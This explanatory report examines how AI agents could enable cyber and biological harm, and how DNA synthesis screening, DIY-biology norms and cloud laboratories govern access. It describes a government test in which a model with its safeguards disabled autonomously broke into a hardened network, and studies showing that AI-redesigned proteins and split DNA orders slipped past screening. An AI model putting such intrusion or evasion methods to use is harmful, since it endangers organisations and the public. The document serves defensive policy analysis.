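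Amazon's case is the closest to the Korean one. The attacker had limited technical ability, wanted money and succeeded against devices with weak basic security. The attacker usually gave up on better-protected networks and looked for easier ones. An agent may therefore let an unskilled person attack many more targets, but not defeat a competent defence.

These cases cannot show how common misuse is, because companies publish only what they detect and choose to disclose, and a provider sees only the activity on its own services. Misuse by someone who runs an open-weight model privately will appear in such reports only if a victim or an outside investigator finds evidence of it.

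### A test against a hardened network

By December 2026 there was evidence that agents could also defeat much better security, at least in tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose design had gone through a security review. The builders planted no way in, so a model had to find its own, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

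In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a network in all 12 of its runs, with no human help. The estimated cost was $168 for the median run and $50 for the quickest, which took 5 hours 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in a row are too many to be luck, but GPT-6.2 Astra may still fail sometimes, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would manage the same streak about one time in 20.

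This result is more direct evidence about the role of skill than the criminal cases are, because nobody guided the model after it started. If a model can do the whole job, an expert and a beginner who give it the same instruction can expect similar results.

However, the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the test does not show what someone using the public version could do. A setup error also gave the model extra access at the start, which may have made success more likely.

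No security team was watching the network either. In five hours, staff at a well-run company might notice an intruder, disconnect the affected machines and cancel stolen passwords. The test showed that the model could find a route and follow it to the end, but not whether it could stay hidden or find another route after someone closed the first.

An invented example suggests how much this could matter. Suppose that an attack takes 50 actions, and each has an independent 5% chance of alerting an attentive team, which then stops the attack. The chance of finishing unnoticed is:

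0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 7.7%

Monitoring would stop about 12 of every 13 attacks. But an attacker who could try many companies at $168 each would still pay only about $2,200 per success on average, if every unnoticed attack succeeded. So a good defence can protect the company that has it and still leave attacks profitable.

Many organisations lack such a defence. The shortage of round-the-clock monitoring in South Korea suggests that an unwatched network is realistic for some firms, though not for the best-protected ones. After the test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

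### Written tests and laboratory trials in biology

AI greatly helps beginners with biology problems that don't require lab work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were about four times as accurate. Experts using the internet had also attempted four of the sets, and the novices with AI outperformed them on three.

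The result for laboratory work is much weaker. The research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks between June and August 2025. Together, the tasks model making a virus from its genetic code. One group could use AI models, while the other had only the internet. The table gives the main result and the result for cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing outside the body), the task with the most notable difference.

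| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the whole workflow | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed cell culture | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |

On the main measure, then, the estimated uplift was slightly negative:

5.2% − 6.6% = −1.4 percentage points

This estimate is very imprecise because it rests on only nine successes. A rough 95% interval runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, so the trial cannot rule out that AI nearly doubled the completion rate. The cell culture result also fell just short of statistical significance.

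There were signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Combining the results, Active Site estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. If a workflow had three independent steps and AI improved each by that much, overall success would rise 2.7-fold (1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4). At the internet group's completion rate, the AI group would then have had about 14 successes, but it had four. Either the true benefit is smaller, or AI helped less with the steps that stopped most people.

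A large advantage on written tests might shrink in the laboratory for several reasons. A written test requires only the right answer, but a laboratory worker must also put it into practice, which draws on tacit knowledge. The work takes weeks, and a mistake in the first few days may go unnoticed until much later. One very hard step can also make the whole attempt fail, even with good advice about all the others.

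Feedback is probably the most important difference between laboratory work and software development, where an agent can test its own code. In a laboratory, the model usually has only the user's reports to go on. A beginner who does not realise that a cell culture looks unhealthy will not mention it, so the model cannot correct the problem. Even on written problems, models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that beginners struggle to take full advantage of the models' help.

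The laboratory trial may understate the present risk, because much more capable models have appeared since the mid-2025 ones it tested. It may also overstate a real attacker's chances, since the participants had a working laboratory and no need to hide. It is reasonable evidence that the models of that time did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. A larger trial could detect smaller effects. It would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate.

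## DIY biology: open access governed mainly by community norms

The novices in Active Site's trial worked in a laboratory that researchers had set up for them. Members of the public have also been able to build or join laboratories for about 20 years, and security experts have worried for nearly as long that someone would make a weapon in one. DIY biology is an early case of wide access to a dual-use technology with few formal controls.

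DIY biologists work outside universities, companies and government institutes, in garages, kitchens or shared community laboratories. They grow glow-in-the-dark plants, build biological sensors and analyse DNA (Eireiner, 2025, *Make your own laboratory*). The movement began in American cities in the early 2000s, as equipment became cheaper. In 2005 the scientist Rob Carlson wrote in *Wired* that people could put together a basic DNA laboratory from surplus equipment. Jason Bobe and Mackenzie Cowell founded DIYbio.org in 2008 to share methods, and in the early 2010s enthusiasts opened Genspace in Brooklyn and BioCurious in Silicon Valley. Canadian enthusiasts bought supplies on eBay and at American drug companies' sales, and one founder told a government meeting in 2016 that starting a laboratory had cost $3,000.

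The movement is still small. DIYbio's online group had just over 5,100 members in 2022 (Eireiner, 2025, *Envisioning grassroots science*), and far fewer people do regular experiments. The DIYbiosphere, an open database, lists 64 community laboratories and more than 30 active groups. It probably misses many home laboratories, and some of the laboratories it lists may have closed. British organisers use the term "zombie spaces" for laboratories that look active online but never answer messages.

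DIY biology was open to anyone in principle, but it mainly attracted people who already had some scientific training. Of the 152 people who answered Eireiner's 2021 survey, 76% had a natural science degree or were studying for one.

### Codes, house rules and outreach

DIY biologists in Europe and North America drafted the movement's first shared rules in 2011, with help from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. The rules were voluntary codes of ethics under which members were expected to work openly, safely and for peaceful purposes, with no penalties for breaking them.

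Community laboratories made these principles conditions of entry. According to Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, BioCurious required everyone who wanted to do experiments, even professional biologists, to attend a safety session first. Members could work with any organism on an approved list. For anything else they had to apply to a safety committee, which could approve the experiment, change its design or refuse it. London Hackspace has similar house rules, which also require members to recognise when a project counts as genetic modification. From January 2013, anyone without an expert nearby could send questions to volunteer safety professionals through DIYbio.org's "Ask a Biosafety Officer" website.

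These rules had some force because the laboratories controlled things that members needed. British members told Eireiner that their laboratory could get materials they could not normally order to a home address. Anyone it expelled would also lose the equipment and the people who could help when an experiment failed. The rules could not restrain someone who could do without all this.

The FBI's programme on weapons of mass destruction contacted DIY biologists so that agents would know the laboratories and their members would know whom to call about a suspicious newcomer. This places little burden on honest members, but it works only if someone notices a problem and trusts the FBI enough to report it. It is also hard to evaluate, since a lack of reports could mean either good behaviour or a lack of trust.

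Other governments handled contact with DIY biologists differently. The Public Health Agency of Canada held national meetings for them in 2016 and 2020. It relied heavily on their laboratories to regulate themselves, though the laboratories had to meet the same safety requirements as university ones. Eireiner interviewed DIY biologists of three nationalities, and the Canadians were the happiest with their regulator. Most of the British interviewees had never heard from theirs, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), though an official said it gathered covert "intelligence" on possible threats. In Germany the states oversee laboratories, and DIY biologists could struggle to find the right official.

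Sundaram argues in *Biosafety in DIY-bio laboratories* that debates about new regulation tend to ignore how much these laboratories already regulate themselves. This is fair for established community laboratories, but much less is known about people who work alone at home, whom Eireiner's interviews and survey probably under-represent.

### Did notification rules close British laboratories?

Community biology in Britain peaked around 2016–17, and several laboratories have closed since. Some commentators link the decline to the Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014, which require people to notify the Health and Safety Executive before they start genetic modification work. If they are right, even a light rule can badly damage a volunteer community.

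The timing does not fit well. Activity kept growing for two or three years after the regulations came in, and the regulations replaced rules from 2000 that already required notification. Organisers gave Eireiner other explanations, including high rents, lack of funding and a sharp fall in membership during the COVID-19 pandemic. MadLab in Manchester closed its biology laboratory because other opportunities had come up. One organiser said that no British policy had been a barrier, and found HSE's guidance much more detailed than anything in the United States.

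A weaker version of the claim has more support. Other British members said that following the rules took a lot of work and money, and that newcomers to genetic engineering faced very high barriers. In 2022 only two community laboratories, in London and Cambridge, had approval for such work. The work and expense of following the rules could stop a laboratory from opening, or weaken one that later closed when its rent went up. Eireiner would probably have missed some such cases, because she interviewed only seven British DIY biologists and found them mainly through events, referrals and existing laboratories.

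Laboratories also closed where members liked the regulator. Montreal's laboratory gave up its space in 2022, and Toronto's group seems to have gone dormant. So far, the evidence for the British claim is only a loose coincidence in timing. A better test would compare how often British laboratories closed depending on whether they did genetic modification, because the notification rule applies only to that work.

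### Tacit knowledge and the missing attacks

The anthrax letters of 2001, the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, came before DIY biologists had organised. Yet by 2014 many security experts believed that biology was becoming easy enough for amateurs, and therefore terrorists, to engineer. Jefferson and colleagues replied that this view overlooked tacit knowledge, both the kind individuals gain through practice and the kind teams develop when specialists from different fields work together.

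Jefferson and colleagues give examples of how hard simple tasks can be. A group at MadLab tried to copy DNA with a home-made machine and found that the hardest part was using a micropipette, a hand tool for moving tiny amounts of liquid. Experienced users said it had taken them weeks to learn. Students in iGEM, an international competition in engineering organisms, struggled even with professional supervision. One student planned to do both computer modelling and laboratory work but gave up the laboratory work after a few weeks because there was no time to learn the basics. Jefferson and colleagues also report a comparison with aircraft. Manufacturers build aircraft from standard parts, but this has not enabled the general public to build one and fly passengers in it.

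This is good evidence that beginners find biology difficult. It is weaker as an explanation for the lack of attacks, partly because most DIY biologists are not beginners and partly because there are so few of them. Suppose, as in the earlier illustrative example, that one person in a million wants to cause serious harm. The expected number among the online group's members is:

5,100 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 0.005

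The group would then have about a 99.5% chance of containing no such person, regardless of how easy the biology was or how good the movement's codes were. Even if intent were 100 times as common, the chance would be about 60%. The movement's clean record is therefore weak evidence of whether difficulty or community norms would stop a determined attacker.

Critics of the tacit-knowledge argument also point out that people can learn. Community laboratories put beginners beside trained scientists and run practical workshops. One British DIY biologist told Eireiner that many people had learned PCR, the standard method of copying DNA, in an afternoon. A beginner can complete a prepared exercise long before they can work out alone why an experiment has failed, which may explain why people learned PCR so quickly but needed weeks to master a pipette. Community laboratories find it hard to teach people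 to work independently. Qualified volunteers are scarce, and another organiser compared learning laboratory work to an apprenticeship, in which trainees shadow someone full-time.

AI can now do part of a mentor's job, such as suggesting why an experiment failed. Active Site's trial found no clear benefit from AI across a whole laboratory workflow, but it tested models much weaker than today's.

AI may also weaken community oversight before it can make any novice a competent virologist. A Canadian member told Eireiner that newcomers have to be part of the community to succeed, so other people get to know them. Someone who asks an AI model for help instead does not have to explain their project to other members.

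### The Las Vegas garage

Community norms cannot influence someone who never joins the community. On 31 January 2026, police and FBI agents began searching two houses in Las Vegas. ABC News (2026) reported that they sent more than 1,000 samples for testing, and many headlines described an illegal "biolab". The investigators' findings fall well short of proving that a person can set up a working biology laboratory at home, although some commentators have since treated the case as proof.

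The house that held most of the material belonged to Jia Bei Zhu, who was already in custody over an unlicensed laboratory in a warehouse in Reedley, California. Officials discovered the warehouse laboratory in late 2022 because of a garden hose sticking out of the building. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found at least 20 infectious agents there, including HIV and tuberculosis, and a freezer labeled "Ebola". In 2026 a federal court convicted Zhu of conspiracy, selling more than a million fraudulent COVID-19 tests and lying to the Food and Drug Administration. None of the convictions concerned the infectious agents, according to ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026). Zhu's lawyers have asked for a new trial, and in October the court moved sentencing to 14 December, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of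 Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026).

In Las Vegas, the FBI found mostly components for medical test kits. It also found flu vaccine ingredients and some old influenza samples, which genetic sequencing showed were neither new nor engineered, according to KTNV's *Inside the Las Vegas biolab*. Some samples carried patients' personal details from local medical facilities, which raised suspicions of fraud. According to KNPR (2026), the FBI said that nothing it had identified endangered the public, but many samples were too degraded to identify.

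The laboratory had also tested only 15 of the 1,266 samples, according to *Chinese Biolab Investigation* (2026), a set of slides from the Southern Nevada Counter Terrorism Center (SNCTC). If those 15 were chosen at random and none was dangerous, up to 18% of the full set could still be dangerous, at the 95% confidence level. The result would be more reassuring if investigators had picked the most suspicious samples first, but the slides do not give the method of selection. They do mention plans for more tests.

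Investigators also did not establish what the material was for. They speculated that it was left over from Reedley or from an abandoned plan to open a medical laboratory in Las Vegas. None of the published findings show that anyone did experiments in the garage. Zhu's lawyer denied that his client was involved in any laboratory there, according to TribLive. Prosecutors dropped a federal gun charge against the property manager, who still faced a state charge of improperly disposing of hazardous waste when KTNV reported the decision.

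The case is weak evidence about what hobbyists can do, because it involved stored material and a commercial test-kit business, but it is better evidence of a gap in official oversight. SNCTC dates the material's move to the house to late 2023, after officials had searched the Reedley warehouse, so it sat there for about two years. The slides list a lack of clear authority to regulate or investigate among the main lessons, and *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity* (Howell, 2026) also calls for better oversight.

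Stricter policing of home laboratories also has drawbacks. In July 2026, FBI and hazardous-materials teams went to the home of an 18-year-old graduate in Irvine, California, who was doing independent cancer research. It was the second such response that year, and the family's lawyer called it a misunderstanding about legal chemicals, according to *FBI swarms Irvine teen scientist's 2nd home after rental house raid* (Silva, 2026). Officials can struggle to tell an enthusiast from a threat when nobody else knows the person's work.

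### When norms have a chance of working

Members of a shared laboratory know what others are working on because they meet in person and can see the next bench. Newcomers stand out because someone has to train them, often for many hours. Experiments take weeks and often fail, so other members have time to ask questions and many chances to become suspicious of anyone with a hidden purpose. Canadian members argued against further regulation on much the same grounds, though a few worried about visitors who knew little about safety.

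Norms weaken when any of these conditions is missing. A person in a home laboratory works alone. Ottawa's group moved online during the pandemic, so members could exchange advice but not watch each other work. In a "zombie space", nobody answers a newcomer's first message.

AI agents meet none of the conditions. A customer can sign up in minutes, work alone and finish a day's worth of software work before anyone else knows about it. Other customers never see the work, so a code of conduct would do little unless the provider, or a supplier of something the user needs, could check what users were doing.

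## Gene synthesis screening: checking both the order and the customer

In biology, some suppliers can make such checks. Scientists usually order a gene by entering its sequence on a company's website, and the company makes the DNA and ships it. They often have no alternative, because most groups that can join short pieces of DNA cannot make the pieces themselves, as *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* points out. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* calls synthetic DNA the most valuable chokepoint against biological threats. Almost every route to an engineered pandemic pathogen depends on it, and only a few companies and countries make complex genes.

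Before shipping, a gene synthesis company that screens its orders looks for sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA that help make a pathogen or toxin dangerous. It also checks that the customer has a legitimate use for the order.

### One order, from website to laboratory

Suppose a university laboratory developing a vaccine orders a gene from a virus on the US list of dangerous pathogens. The order is a string of nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. Software compares overlapping stretches of the string with databases of known sequences. It also translates the DNA into the proteins it could encode, in six ways, because a cell might read either strand and start at any of three positions. Under the method that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) recommended in 2010, the software flags a stretch if its closest match comes from a regulated pathogen or toxin,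 but not if a harmless organism matches equally well.

The software flags the vaccine laboratory's gene, and a human expert reviews the match. Under the industry's main protocol, the expert can accept the order, reject it or ask for further checks on the customer. The company already has the customer's name, institution, address and contact details, which it collects for every order. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers* sets out what US rules from 2024 added for flagged orders. The company had to confirm that the customer belonged to a genuine institution with a reason to use synthetic DNA, and that the customer needed this sequence. It also had to ask whether anyone else would receive the DNA, and check them too. Warning signs include a stated use that does not fit the customer's job, or an odd request about payment or delivery.

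In this case the university's biosafety officer confirms the project and the company ships the gene. If the officer had never heard of the customer, the company should have refused the order and reported it, usually to the weapons-of-mass-destruction coordinator at the nearest FBI office. Reporting has been less firmly established than refusal. *Gene Synthesis Security* (2024), by the US biotechnology commission NSCEB, outlines the process and says a company that refuses an order "may alert authorities".

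Whatever it decides, the company keeps a record of the flag, its exchanges with the customer and its reasons. The 2024 rules required companies to keep these records for at least three years, while the industry protocol and the newest US policy require eight. HHS originally chose eight years because US prosecutors have that long to charge someone with possessing a biological agent for no peaceful purpose.

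### Why one check is not enough

Now suppose the same order comes from a month-old company with no laboratory, whose only director wants the gene sent to a flat. The two orders are for identical sequences, so no improvement in the screening software could distinguish them, and the provider would have to check the customer.

Checking only customers would waste staff time. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a company receives 100,000 orders a year, 1,000 of them contain a sequence of concern, and one of those 1,000 comes from someone who intends harm. If the company spent half an hour investigating the customer behind each order, it would need 50,000 hours of staff time. Investigating only the customers behind the 1,000 flagged orders would take 500 hours, and the other 99% of orders would go through without questions about their purpose. If the company instead refused every flagged order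 without investigating, it would also turn away 999 honest scientists.

Even together, the checks would probably miss a scientist with a real post and a plausible project who intends harm. They can also make it hard for honest people outside institutions to order genes. According to *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis*, members of the main industry consortium supply genes from regulated pathogens only to genuine government, university, non-profit or industrial laboratories. HHS's 2010 guidance let customers without an affiliation offer references instead.

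### From an industry protocol to federal policy

In 2002, scientists in New York State announced that they had made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without using any live virus. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how companies started to screen orders in response to worries about such work, and partly to influence any laws that might follow. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* invented a company and had a fragment of the smallpox virus's genome delivered to a house in London. The fragment was harmless, with 78 of the genome's about 185,000 letters, but the story showed that many companies did not check their orders.

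The industry then argued about how thorough screening should be. In 2009 two large manufacturers proposed replacing human review with an automatic comparison of orders against a preselected list of worrying sequences, which they would keep updating. This would have been faster and cheaper, but critics said it would catch less than the methods many firms already used, and by September the two had withdrawn the plan. That November, five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its Harmonized Screening Protocol kept review by a human expert and covered both orders and customers.

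US government rules followed, and each version was broader or firmer than the last.

| US rules | Whom they bind | What suppliers should screen | Who verifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 guidance | Nobody | Double-stranded DNA, for regulated pathogens and toxins | Nobody |
| 2023 guidance | Nobody | DNA and RNA of 50 nucleotides or more, including dangerous sequences from unregulated organisms | Nobody |
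| 2024 Framework | Buyers with federal research funding | DNA and RNA, in 200-nucleotide stretches at first and 50 from October 2026 | Suppliers themselves |
| 2026 National Policy | Buyers with federal life-science funding | Every order of 50 nucleotides or more | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |

The 2023 guidance also extended responsibility to research institutions, resellers and makers of synthesis machines. HHS (2023) said screening should eventually cover every sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity, as information about those sequences improved. No complete database of them existed, so companies had to make many of the judgements themselves.

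The 2024 Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening first gave screening real force by requiring scientists with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that declared they followed it. Few suppliers would want to lose those customers, so a condition on grants could change how private companies treated all their customers. However, the Framework relied on suppliers' own declarations, and agencies never produced the planned tests.

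The funding requirement was due to start on 26 April 2025. In January the new Trump administration revoked the executive order behind it, and on 5 May another order called for revising or replacing the Framework within 90 days. Epstein and colleagues treat the May order as cancelling the Framework, but the Johns Hopkins Center found that the order does not explicitly cancel it. Some academics told Epstein and colleagues they did not know which rules applied.

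The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains the main changes. Suppliers must use screening systems that NIST has verified, and NIST will test the suppliers too. Screening systems will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years. As of December 2026, the policy is still being phased in, and it takes full effect in October 2027.

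The bioengineer Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly, according to 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. The policy also doesn't cover privately funded companies and individuals, so a DIY biologist who pays for their own DNA can still buy from a supplier that does no screening.

IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, makes the Common Mechanism, a free, open-source program that compares orders with sequences of concern. People sometimes confuse it with the Framework or its replacement, neither of which is software. Under the Framework, a supplier could use this program, a commercial product or its own system, but still had to investigate customers, report suspicious orders and keep records.

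### Proposed laws in the United States and Europe

The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), which senators introduced in January 2026, would close the gap for private buyers. It would require every company selling synthetic DNA or synthesis machines in the United States to screen orders and verify customers, whoever is paying. The Department of Commerce would list the sequences of concern. A related bill, H.R. 10197, is before the House of Representatives.

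Neither bill had passed by mid-November, and both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the bills and pass a single law early in the next Congress. Mandatory screening has unusually wide support. Major US synthesis companies have endorsed legislation that covers the whole market, and heads of leading AI laboratories joined some of AI's critics in calling for mandatory screening in an open letter that HEAL Security reproduced.

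Britain has relied on guidance published in October 2024, which covers suppliers, resellers, users and makers of synthesis machines. It is similar to the American guidance. It also recommends that suppliers request proof of legal authorisation for some sequences and ask regular customers to update their details every 18 months.

The European Union may go further than either country. Its Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025, would make screening a legal duty for sellers of both DNA and synthesis machines. The act was still under consideration in June 2026.

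### What tests of screening have found

In January 2018 the Canadian virologist David Evans and colleagues reported that they had made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA ordered from a company. Horsepox is not a regulated virus, but it belongs to the same family as smallpox. The purchase was legal and the customers were genuine scientists, so screening was not designed to stop them. Screening only for listed pathogens can let through a close relative of one, and checking customers cannot stop a respected team from publishing work that someone else might misuse. The case helped persuade US officials to look beyond regulated organisms in 2023.

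AI creates a different problem for the sequence check because it can design proteins that differ from any in a database. In October 2025, researchers from Microsoft, several DNA companies and IBBIS reported in *Science* that some AI-designed versions of dangerous proteins could get past screening tools. They also helped develop an update to the software, which flagged all but 3% of the malicious orders in a second round of tests, according to Epstein and colleagues.

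Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four updated tools against a harder set of AI-redesigned sequences. Two were reliable without further changes, even on pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, and newer versions of the other two performed better than before. Updates can therefore close gaps in screening, at least for known types of redesign, but software companies have to keep finding the gaps first, and suppliers have to install the updates. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, warn that AI agents may already have made many current screening procedures inadequate without further fixes.

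A 3% miss rate deters more than it might seem to, provided that companies follow up what they catch. If someone places five malicious orders and the results are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 14%

The chance that the software flags at least one of the five is almost 100%, so an attacker would run a high risk of exposure for a fairly low chance of success. That risk deters attackers only if someone acts on the flags.

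The best evidence on follow-up is a purchasing test by Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026), in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*. With the knowledge of law enforcement, they ordered legal fragments of DNA from the 1918 influenza virus, and in some cases from the gene for ricin, from 38 suppliers. They designed the orders so that any company following the US guidance of the time could detect them. The results were poor:

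| Outcome | Suppliers |
|---|---|
| Shipped fragments | 36 of 38 |
| Asked for proof of authorisation, among those that shipped | 1 of 36 |

Only one supplier asked questions, and it asked about ricin but sent the influenza fragments without comment. Several weeks later, Edison and colleagues placed easier orders with eight US companies outside the IGSC. Police contacts were supposed to have spoken to these companies by then. All eight shipped the orders, and none verified the customer's identity.

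The IGSC called the study misleading, saying that suppliers knew the orders came from people connected to prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and that its members had screened correctly. Edison and colleagues, however, describe the customer as a pseudonym with no publications in molecular biology, ordering for a non-profit with no laboratory. The second round weakens the IGSC's objection but included none of the consortium's members, so it is still unclear how many of them would have refused a complete stranger.

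Several IGSC companies told the researchers that they had detected the sequences but shipped them anyway, because the fragments were legal and individually harmless. Better screening software alone would not have prevented these shipments.

The test is strong evidence against the voluntary system as it worked before the 2024 Framework, because the first results came out in May 2024. It provides little evidence about suppliers that have changed their practices since then. It also measured only access to DNA. A buyer would still have to produce an infectious virus, which Edison and colleagues describe as harder than the laboratory work in their study.

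### What screening costs

Automated screening is now cheap. The Common Mechanism and SecureDNA are both free, and SecureDNA compares orders in encrypted form so that neither the customer's design nor the list of dangerous sequences leaks. The larger expense is paying experts to investigate flagged orders. Companies told HHS in 2020 that screening had become a much bigger share of their costs because DNA was getting cheaper while expert staff were not.

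The cost also depends on a company's size:

cost per order = fixed annual cost ÷ orders per year + share flagged × cost of each follow-up

As an invented example, suppose that any supplier needs $200,000 a year for basic screening staff and systems, that 1% of orders raise a flag, and that each follow-up costs $50. A company with 500,000 orders a year pays $0.90 per order, while one with 5,000 pays $40.50. If an average order sells for $100, screening takes less than 1% of the large company's revenue and about 40% of the small one's. A rule that large suppliers barely notice could therefore push small ones out of the market, or tempt them to screen less carefully.

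A shared list of sequences of concern would reduce the fixed part, since each company would not have to compile its own. Suppliers asked the government for one in 2020, and NIST is now supposed to maintain it. Faster ways to verify customers would reduce the rest. Edison and colleagues propose that scientists register online for the regulated fragments they need and receive a digital certificate that any supplier could check instantly.

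Whether screening is worth its cost depends heavily on how likely an attack is. Righetti's central estimates of deaths from deliberate epidemics were about 2,000 a year without AI and 14,000 in the scenario with it. If screening prevented one in ten of those deaths, it would save 200 lives a year without AI and 1,400 with it. If it cost $100 million a year worldwide, a figure invented for illustration, each life saved would cost $500,000 without AI and about $71,000 with it.

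Some researchers dispute that screening would prevent even that many. They think it is largely for show because universities and funders already oversee dangerous work. This is a fair point about scientists at well-run institutions, but not about customers without one. A more serious objection is that an attacker refused by one supplier might go to another.

### The least careful supplier

Voluntary screening puts careful companies at a competitive disadvantage. A supplier that holds up an order to contact a biosafety officer may lose the customer to one that ships immediately, and several companies told Edison and colleagues that this was why they could not ask for authorisation. Suppliers that don't screen also attract dangerous customers, who have the most to gain from avoiding questions.

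NTI estimates that IGSC members hold about 80% of the world market, so roughly one order in five probably goes unscreened. That figure can make the system look safer than it is, because an attacker can choose a supplier outside the IGSC, and the remaining 20% of the market could be a large number of small companies.

If the attacker does not know which suppliers are careful, partial coverage still helps. Monrad and colleagues, who work for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030, and 90% to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. Suppose that 80% of suppliers screen and catch 90% of dangerous orders. For someone who picks a supplier at random, the chance of detection is:

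0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

Screening provides no protection against someone who knows which suppliers do not screen. IFP therefore argues that screening by about 80% of suppliers could meaningfully reduce the risk, as long as outsiders cannot tell which 20% do not screen. This secrecy is hard to combine with rules based on research funding, because honest scientists need to know which suppliers qualify. Under the 2024 Framework, the Johns Hopkins Center published a list of suppliers that had declared their compliance.

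A law that covers every seller removes much of the problem, and there is some evidence from France that this works. French law controls certain fragments of dangerous pathogens' DNA, with criminal penalties for violations. After the authorities publicised this in 2024, more suppliers to French researchers adopted screening tools, including companies that had earlier turned down free ones. Edison and colleagues, who report this, develop or advocate such tools, and their comparison was not controlled, but the increase occurred specifically among the companies that the law affected.

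National laws leave out foreign suppliers, and Edison and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese companies, which they did not test, have 40% of the world market. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that the United States could spread screening by requiring it of companies that sell to American customers. Foreign companies that want American business would then have a reason to screen, but those that sell only at home would not.

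### Machines that remove the supplier

Some laboratories no longer need to order DNA because they can make it on site with a benchtop synthesiser. No company inspects what they make, so it goes unscreened unless the machine has a check built in. These machines are still expensive and limited. IFP's *Securing benchtop DNA synthesizers* lists a 2021 model that costs $292,000 and makes strands of up to 120 nucleotides, which it describes as too short to be of immediate help in assembling a whole genome. Other companies are working on machines that can make entire genes.

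The 2023 guidance recommended that manufacturers sell only to legitimate customers, track the machines and build screening into them. The stricter 2026 policy requires new machines to reject any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, and lets them work offline only under conditions that NIST has approved. This restores a check, but it has to withstand an owner who has physical control of the machine and plenty of time to try to bypass it.

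The new requirements do not apply to the many machines already in laboratories. 王 reports that Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, told *Science* that these machines could still be misused. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but does not require it. Little effort has gone into securing benchtop machines, and Monrad and colleagues could not find anyone working on it full-time.

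The 2024 Framework suggested a partial remedy. Some synthesisers run only on chemicals sold by their manufacturer, and the Framework asked manufacturers to supply these only to legitimate users, even when the customer had bought the machine before the rules existed. Without this control, the owner of an old synthesiser is in much the same position as someone running an open-weight model, although the model needs no further supplies from its developer.

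## Cloud laboratories: access through an operator who can see the work

In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet, and robots do the experiments in a building the operator controls. The operator keeps the equipment, whereas a benchtop synthesiser lets its owner make DNA without a supplier. Because the operator has the machines, the chemicals and a record of every step, it can in principle check far more than a company that only ships DNA.

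Cloud laboratories predate today's AI models. Transcriptic, a Silicon Valley start-up founded in 2012, fitted about 20 devices into each Plexiglas "workcell", a robotic laboratory the size of a parking space (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019). In *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025) found operators in the United States, Britain, China, Canada and Singapore, though the number of facilities still seemed small. The US National Science Foundation is funding more cloud laboratories in a network of universities that includes Caltech, Northwestern and the University of Maryland, according to Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology company that is supplying the robots.

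### From instructions to results

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of 78 mixtures produces the most of a certain protein. She opens an account with her name, affiliation and payment details, then uses the operator's software to specify the ingredients, volumes, temperatures and measurements. The software turns this into code for the machines. She can mail in her own samples or use the operator's stock. Robotic arms carry plastic plates between instruments that dispense liquids, keep the plates warm and take readings. Results often appear almost immediately, so she can adjust the experiment while it runs. Afterwards she downloads the data, and the operator may ship her the products.

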